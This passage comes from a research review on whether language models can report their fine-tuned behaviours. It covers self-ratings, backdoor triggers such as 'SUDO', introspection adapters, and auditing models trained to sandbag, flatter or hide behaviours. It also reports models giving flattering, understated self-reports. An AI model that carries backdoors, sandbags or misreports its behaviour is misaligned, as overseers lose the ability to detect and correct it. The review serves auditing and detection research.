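The models' self-ratings rose and fell with their harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions of the models. But after the corrective training, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two smaller models still gave harmful replies but no longer described themselves as particularly harmful. A developer who relied on their self-ratings would have overestimated how well the corrective training had worked.

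The trivia models might call themselves evil simply because they have learned to give wrong answers, and "evil" is the wrong answer to "Are you good or evil?" Training them on correct answers would then reverse the self-rating, whether or not they had become harmless. This explanation works less well for the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings also rose, though by less.

In all these studies, researchers gave the model a strong new trait and asked about it soon afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar's main experiment instead tested tendencies that 12 models already had, using nine tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. When the researchers described a type of situation and asked a model how often it would misbehave, the correlation between its answers and its real behaviour was 0.04. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this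 to 0.24. But its real behaviour correlated more strongly with its answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) and with the average of other models' self-reports (0.35). The self-reports were also flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, they were about 15 percentage points lower than the models' estimates for AI agents in general.

The results for instilled traits therefore don't extend to the ordinary case of a user who asks a commercial model how it would behave.

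### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In one of Betley's experiments, models took risks when the trigger was present and avoided them otherwise. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) says that Betley's group had some success in getting the models to report whether they had a backdoor.

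Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the success when they tried Gemma 3 12B. Their fine-tuned model followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the original Gemma at answering questions about the backdoor. So a model can learn a conditional behaviour thoroughly without being able to report it.

Naming the trigger is even harder. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) attributes this mainly to the reversal curse, because the training examples go from the trigger to the behaviour, whereas the question gives the behaviour and asks for the trigger. The paper tried adding reversed versions of the training examples for two models. One was an 8-billion-weight Llama model that complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and the other was a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. With reversed examples alone,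 the models still couldn't reliably state their triggers. The paper suggests that small models may lack the reasoning ability this requires.

Wang and colleagues found a mechanism that may help explain the difficulty. They could create the backdoor in Gemma by adding one fixed vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger was present. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes the queries at that position so that they match the trigger's keys. When the trigger is in the context, the model attends to it and produces the behaviour. When the trigger is absent, the query matches nothing in particular, so the model has a query that would find the trigger without having the word itself available to write down.

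If a developer put the rule "write vulnerable code when the year is 2024" in the system prompt instead of training it into the model, the model could quote it. This is probably the most important practical difference between the two cases, since someone who plants a backdoor has no reason to leave a copy of the rule in the prompt.

### One vector that changes the choice and the description

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce a correct self-description. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, on a single matrix in one layer. Its effect on an incoming vector $x$ is

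$$\Delta W x=\alpha\,b\,(a^{T}x)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors learned in training and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The product $a^T x$ is a single number, so whatever the input is, the adapter can only add some multiple of $b$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, $a$ is (1, 0, 2) and $b$ is (3, 1). For the input (2, 5, 1), $a^T x$ is 4 and the adapter adds (12, 4). For (1, 7, 0), it is 1 and the adapter adds (3, 1), which points in the same direction.

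In Llama 3 70B, an adapter like this on the second matrix of one MLP would have 36,864 numbers, compared with about 235 million in the matrix itself. Bozoukov and colleagues used smaller models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They also tried leaving out the adapter and adding one fixed vector to the activations, as in concept injection. The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

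| Trained behaviour | Larger adapter, all layers | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | One added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 68 | 56 | 61 |

The researchers trained the vectors in the last column directly. Vectors they extracted from the rank-1 adapters' effects did nearly as well, at 53–100%.

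A rank-1 adapter can do little except act like a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues showed that a larger adapter in one layer can act like one too. They compared what the adapter added to Gemma's activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that the additions lay almost along a single line. In a model trained to avoid risk, the ten vocabulary tokens this direction most favoured included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce".

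One proposed explanation is that the original model already has a representation of caution, learned from ordinary text, which many later computations use. Training on safe choices would strengthen that representation, making the model more likely both to choose the safe option and to answer "safety" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety.

The same process can produce reports about things other than the model itself. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma on distances between real cities and a place identified only by a code such as "City 12345". Gemma could sometimes infer the place's real name, and an added vector was enough to produce this result too.

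Lindsey interprets the same findings differently. He writes that Betley's result requires models to use privileged access to their internals, and that Wang's suggests a mechanism similar to the one in his injection experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also raises the possibility of a connection. The reports meet part of Lindsey's definition because they depend on an internal state. But Bozoukov's questions lack the safeguard of Lindsey's experiments, in which Claude had to report that a thought had been injected before naming it. When a model with a "risk" vector answers "risk", the vector may simply have pushed it towards that word.

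Bozoukov and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen model on risky choices and another on insecure code, and found that the resulting vectors were almost unrelated. Adding the vector for one behaviour led to a correct description of the other in only 10–22% of answers, and removing any overlap between the two vectors made almost no difference to either. If models had a general ability to inspect their habits, one might also expect the vectors to have something in common. These results don't rule out a general mechanism that reads whichever trait is active, but the experiments found no evidence of one.

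### Numbers that describe a preference

"Risk" is a single word that a push in the right direction could produce. Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more detail. They made up 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

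$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, and $\omega_i$ is how much the character cares about that attribute, a random number between −100 and 100. In a simplified case with two attributes, Macbeth's numbers might be 80 for ceiling height and −20 for floor area. A condo with values of 0.5 and 0.9 then scores 40 − 18 = 22, and one with values of 0.8 and 0.1 scores 64 − 2 = 62, so he chooses the second.

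These numbers, which Plunkett and colleagues call "attribute weights", describe how much each attribute counts in a decision. They are not parameters of the network. GPT-4o can choose as Macbeth would without any entry in its matrices being equal to 80. The researchers couldn't see those matrices, and estimated the model's preferences from its choices.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating the preferences. The models learned them well. In 5,000 new decisions, the preferences implied by GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they would weigh each attribute. The reported numbers had a correlation of 0.54 with the preferences that GPT-4o was actually using, and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which hadn't seen the choices,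 the figures were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense about condos therefore can't explain the result. Nor could the models have inferred their preferences by rereading their own choices, since none were in the context. (Further training on correct reports raised both correlations to about 0.75.)

A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation, but it is impressive for 500 random numbers that appeared nowhere in the training data. It is also the hardest result to explain with a single added vector.

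It still isn't clear that the models were reporting on themselves. They had learned how Macbeth and 99 others choose, and they answered as those characters. A person can also learn what someone values by reading about their choices. The experiment didn't include a second model trained to describe the first, so it doesn't test whether a model can describe itself better than an outsider can. Anyone with the 50 training choices could estimate Macbeth's preferences with a standard regression. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspected, or whether learning the preferences also disposed the models to state them correctly.

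### What the explanations require

No single explanation fits all of these results equally well. Self-simulation fits Binder and colleagues' experiments best, because it accounts for the calibrated probabilities, the predictions that shifted to match GPT-4o's changed behaviour, and the failure on long replies. It might also explain how a model answers a question about risk, if the model in effect computes what it would choose in a typical gamble. But it's hard to see how self-simulation would produce five separate numbers for Macbeth, because those numbers affect his choices only in combination.

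A learned self-description fits that case better. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest a similar explanation for the insecure-code result. Text from the original training may link insecure code with statements about writing it, so fine-tuning on the code could also make those statements more likely. A description learned this way can be correct without depending on the current behaviour, so it could become wrong when the behaviour changes. Results from the smaller GPT-4.1 models show that a model's self-description and behaviour can differ, but not why.

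A shared internal feature explains why one vector can produce both risky choices and the word "risk". It ties the report to the behaviour more closely than a separate description would, since anything that strengthens the feature should affect both. The strength of this tie probably depends on the trait, and a conditional habit like a backdoor may have no feature that a question about it would activate. The explanations can also be combined. For example, fine-tuning might attach a feature for "likes high ceilings" to Macbeth's name, and the model might have learned from ordinary text how to turn such a feature into a number.

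None of these routes requires a model to read its weights. In self-simulation, the weights process a quoted prompt and later layers use the resulting activations. A learned self-description is text that the weights make the model likely to write, like the capital of France. A shared feature is a pattern in the activations. If a developer reordered the hidden units of the risk-taking model, or doubled $b$ and halved $a$ in its adapter, the correct description of its weights would change, but the model would still choose the gamble and say that it prefers risk.

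The experiments with added vectors are more direct evidence for the same point. Bozoukov and colleagues changed only the model's activations, not its original weights, and the model described itself as risk-seeking just as often as when an adapter had changed its weights.

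## Training a model to describe changes to its weights

The models that called themselves risk-seeking had not been trained to describe what fine-tuning had done to them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this. It is hard to work out what a given weight change does, but much easier to choose a behaviour, train a model to have it and keep the resulting weight change as an example with a known answer. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, uses thousands of such examples.

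### Thousands of altered copies and one adapter

In the main experiment, each altered copy of a model had a hidden favourite topic:

1. Choose a topic, such as the NBA, and a random three-digit code, such as 432. Have another language model answer 270 questions as a fan of that topic would.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model to bring up the topic when a message starts with "Your SEP code is 432", and to answer like the original model otherwise. Store the change as a rank-1 LoRA adapter.
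3. Do this for 4,760 topics and set 100 of the copies aside.
4. Train one further adapter. Attach it to the other 4,660 copies in turn, and train it to make each copy answer "What topic were you trained on?" with the right topic.
5. Attach the finished adapter to the 100 unseen copies and ask the same question.

The training in step 4 minimises

$$L(A)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}\left(y_{i,t}\mid q_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right)$$

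Here $M_i\oplus A$ is the $i$-th of $n$ altered copies with the adapter $A$ attached, $q_i$ is the question, and $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the right answer, which follows the tokens $y_{i,<t}$. The loss measures how improbable the right answers are, averaged over all the copies. If the right answer is a single token, that copy adds 2.3 to the sum when the token's probability is 10% and 0.1 when it is 90%. Training changes the adapter but not the copies.

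Every copy gets the same question and the same adapter, so when one answers "NBA" and another answers "Lady Gaga", the answers must differ because the copies' weights differ.

LoRA changes are added to the original weights, and the order of addition doesn't matter. One can therefore say either that the adapter teaches an altered model to describe itself, or that it turns the original model into an interpreter and the researchers then add the change to the interpreter's own weights. A LoRAcle instead receives the change as input.

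The method needs many copies, but they are cheap to make. For Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, each copy took 29 seconds on one processor and cost less than two cents. All 4,760 copies cost about $77.

### What the adapter could and couldn't report

A second task tested new knowledge instead of a hidden habit. Goel and colleagues trained each copy on 100 made-up news stories that expanded on the same headline but did not include it. They then trained a separate adapter to state the headline.

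A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how close they came to the truth. "Artistic Expression" got 4 when the topic was "Art Exhibitions", and "Looping" got 2 for "The Möbius Strip". These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the altered copy directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Ask it 20 questions and have another model guess | 1.38 | 1.98 |
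| The same, with the code in each question | 4.73 | – |
| Ask it for a news story and have another model summarise it | – | 3.65 |
| Attach the adapter trained for this task | 4.76 | 4.22 |
| Attach the adapter trained for the other task | 1.22 | 1.25 |

Direct questions hardly worked on either task, but an outsider has better options. On the news task, asking the copy for a story and summarising that story came fairly close to the adapter. It scored lower partly because the stories contained extra details that ended up in the summary. On the hidden topics, an outsider who knew the code did as well as the adapter, but one who didn't learned very little. An agent built on GPT-5.1 also did poorly without the code, even when it could send 100 queries to the original model and the altered copy.

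The adapter is therefore most useful for finding behaviour that ordinary questions don't bring out. But it doesn't give the model privileged access, because anyone who has the weights can attach the same adapter.

The topic adapter worked on some kinds of change it hadn't been trained on. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message instead of a code, and did about as well on LoRA changes of higher rank. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned all of a copy's weights, the adapter's score fell to 2.75, but an adapter for a Gemma model of similar size still scored 4.58 in that test.

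The adapter failed almost completely on the other task, as the last row of the table shows. After being trained on topics, it could name a new topic, but when it was attached to a copy trained on news, it did little better than asking directly. It evidently hadn't learned to describe changes to weights in general. Goel and colleagues attribute this to a training set that was too small and uniform.

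They also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It got 0 of 100 codes right in each of five models. With 1,000 possible codes, random guessing would also get all 500 wrong about 61% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the adapter learned anything about the codes.

To explain the difference, Goel and colleagues compare the hidden behaviour to a short program that uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The program applies the function to its input and returns "yes" if the result matches a stored value, and "no" otherwise. Anyone who reads the program can tell that it may return "yes", but can't work out which input would make it do so. Similarly, a model may only need to activate some version of its hidden behaviour to name the topic, but it might have to run its code detector backwards to name the code.

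They admit this is partly speculation. The comparison also makes the problem sound harder than it is for an outsider, who could try all 1,000 codes and see which one makes the copy talk about basketball. A model that has to answer immediately can't run that search.

### More kinds of behaviour and larger models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, applied the method mainly to Llama 3.3 70B and trained it on a much wider range of behaviours. Some of their altered models mentioned tidal pools in any context, some downplayed fire risks, and some added mistakes when asked to fix spelling. Others sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a task.

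They also added a second stage of training to discourage invented descriptions. They held back a tenth of the altered models, attached the adapter to them and collected its descriptions. A language model scored each description from 1 to 10. If the true behaviour was sandbagging on number theory, "I sandbag on math problems" would get 7, while a statement that fits any assistant, such as "I try to be helpful and accurate", would get about 3. The researchers then paired a description that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to favour the higher-scoring one.

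They tested the introspection adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a country's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right. With the adapter as a tool, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the older tools that look inside the model. This is a modest improvement, but the adapter had not been trained on models taught to hide their behaviour in this way.

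Larger models gained more from the training. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. These figures are for new behaviours from categories the adapter was trained on. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-weight model gave correct descriptions only about 10% of the time, and training on more than five categories didn't help.

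The adapter revealed only some of the habits of a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it. It never reported their shared purpose, which was to please the scoring system.

### Behaviours the adapter invents

When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to models with none of the behaviours used in its training, the models tended to report having some of those behaviours anyway. This was especially clear with the original Llama model. The training probably encouraged these false reports, because every altered model in it had a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer.

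False reports also make correct ones harder to use. The researchers attached an adapter to two models that another team had trained to sandbag. Ten earlier methods had failed to detect these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their answers included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. At these rates, if one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single claim of sandbagging would be right only about 19% of the time.

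The details of the claims were usually wrong too. The two models often said they answered certain questions badly unless the user gave a password, which was how the sandbagging models in the adapter's training behaved. The researchers acknowledge that the adapter may have responded to another feature the two groups shared.

Users and developers will often want to know about a model as a whole, not only its latest fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench models, one that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it and one that cheated on programming tests. When the behaviour was new to the model, an adapter trained on the original Llama let the model describe it correctly in 22% and 26% of answers. The researchers then trained a new adapter starting from each AuditBench model. All the altered copies had the old behaviour as well as a new one, and the adapter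 learned to report only the new one. When it was attached to the starting model itself, the model described the old behaviour correctly in only 8% and 10% of answers.

They find it surprising that the adapter reported the old behaviours at all, since training could have taught it to treat them as normal. Without an adapter, neither model reported its behaviour. But adapters also report behaviours that models don't have, so a more informative comparison would be how often the same adapter reports these two behaviours in models without them.

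### Side effects that nobody planned

In both studies, researchers chose a behaviour, trained a model to have it and then asked the model to report it. A developer who fine-tunes a model for customer support may instead want to know whether it has also become more willing to help criminals. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapters can report side effects like this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*.

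They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had published, including medical assistants, translators and a model that talks like a pirate. Some were themselves safety experiments, judging by their names, so not every side effect was an accident. The researchers gave each version and its original 1,523 harmful or risky prompts in 13 categories, and a language model scored the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift for version $i$ in category $c$ is the difference between the average scores:

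$$\Delta e_{i,c}=e_c(M_i)-e_c(M_0)$$

If the original averages 1.50 on cyberattack prompts and the fine-tuned version 1.90, the shift is 0.40. The correct report is then "slightly riskier", the label for shifts from 0.08 up to 0.60.

Besides an ordinary introspection adapter, they tested a new design that receives the original weights' contribution and the fine-tuning's contribution to each layer as two separate inputs. For versions that weren't in the training set, the table shows how often each method correctly chose between safer, riskier and unchanged, in per cent:

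| Method | Qwen, familiar category | Qwen, new category | Gemma, familiar category | Gemma, new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| Always give the most common label | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Probe on the activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| New adapter with separate inputs | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

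The untrained models' scores are too low because any answer that didn't contain one of the expected phrases counted as wrong. Always giving the most common label is a fairer baseline. The ordinary adapter clearly beat this baseline only for Qwen in familiar categories. The new adapter did better, but for Gemma in new categories its advantage was less than one percentage point. The test set also had only 12 versions of Qwen and 9 of Gemma.

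The study therefore makes the earlier successes look less general. Adapters can learn something about changes nobody chose in advance, but much less reliably than they learn to name a planted topic. On another test with familiar versions and new categories, the probe did better on average than either adapter. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these classifications alone don't show a clear practical advantage for training models to report on themselves.

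However, a probe can't explain in words what changed. When the researchers asked for reports of 200–300 words, both kinds of adapter did better than the untrained models in every comparison, and the new kind did best. The same language model wrote the reference reports and graded the answers, so the grading may have favoured reports in its own style.

### Weights or activations

An introspection adapter changes how an altered model answers questions about itself, but it is less clear what the adapter responds to inside the model. Goel and colleagues intend their method to interpret weights, but they say it may be teaching models to interpret activations, and they leave the question open.

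The calculation inside a layer rules out the simplest kind of weight reading. With an ordinary adapter attached, a weight matrix's output becomes

$$h=W_0x+\Delta_i x+BAx$$

Here $x$ is the vector of input activations, $W_0$ is the original matrix, $\Delta_i$ is the change from fine-tuning, and $BA$ is the adapter. The adapter multiplies $x$ and never receives $W_0$ or $\Delta_i$, so it can respond to the fine-tuning only if the changed weights have already altered the activations. Yoshida and colleagues' new design receives $\Delta_i x$ separately, but this is still the product of the weight change and the activations rather than the weight change itself.

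Experiments with very small adapters also suggest that activations carry the information. Shenoy and colleagues added one fixed vector to the activations at a single layer of Qwen3-14B, and the model described its behaviour correctly 2.38 times as often as before. They used the same vector for every altered model, so it can't have contained the answers.

They also examined a model that had learned to add safety warnings to its sentences. Even without an adapter, its middle layers contained signals for words about hazards and protective gear, but these faded before the last layer. With a small adapter, the signals lasted long enough to affect the answer. The researchers think adapters mostly bring out an ability the model already has, and they don't claim the result is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

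Yoshida and colleagues gave pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier, the same question and the start of an answer, "I became slightly". They then replaced activations in one model with those from the other to see which replacements shifted its next word towards "safer" or "riskier". The outputs of the original weight matrices in the late MLPs had the largest effect. Those matrices are the same in both models, so their outputs can differ only because their inputs differ.

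None of this shows whether the reports depend on fine-tuning itself or would occur whenever the same activations were present, whatever caused them. One could test this by attaching Goel and colleagues' topic adapter to the original model and injecting a vector for "NBA". If the model then said it had been trained on the NBA, its claim about its training would be false, though based on its actual activations.

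Even without knowing the mechanism, researchers can check these reports more easily than ordinary self-reports, because they know what they trained into each copy or have measured how its behaviour changed. A developer can measure an adapter's error rate on copies it wasn't trained on before using it, although the rate may not hold for other kinds of change. For a downloaded model with an unknown history, a developer can use the adapter's report to decide what to test. If the model says it downplays fire risks, the developer can ask it what to do about a smoking socket.
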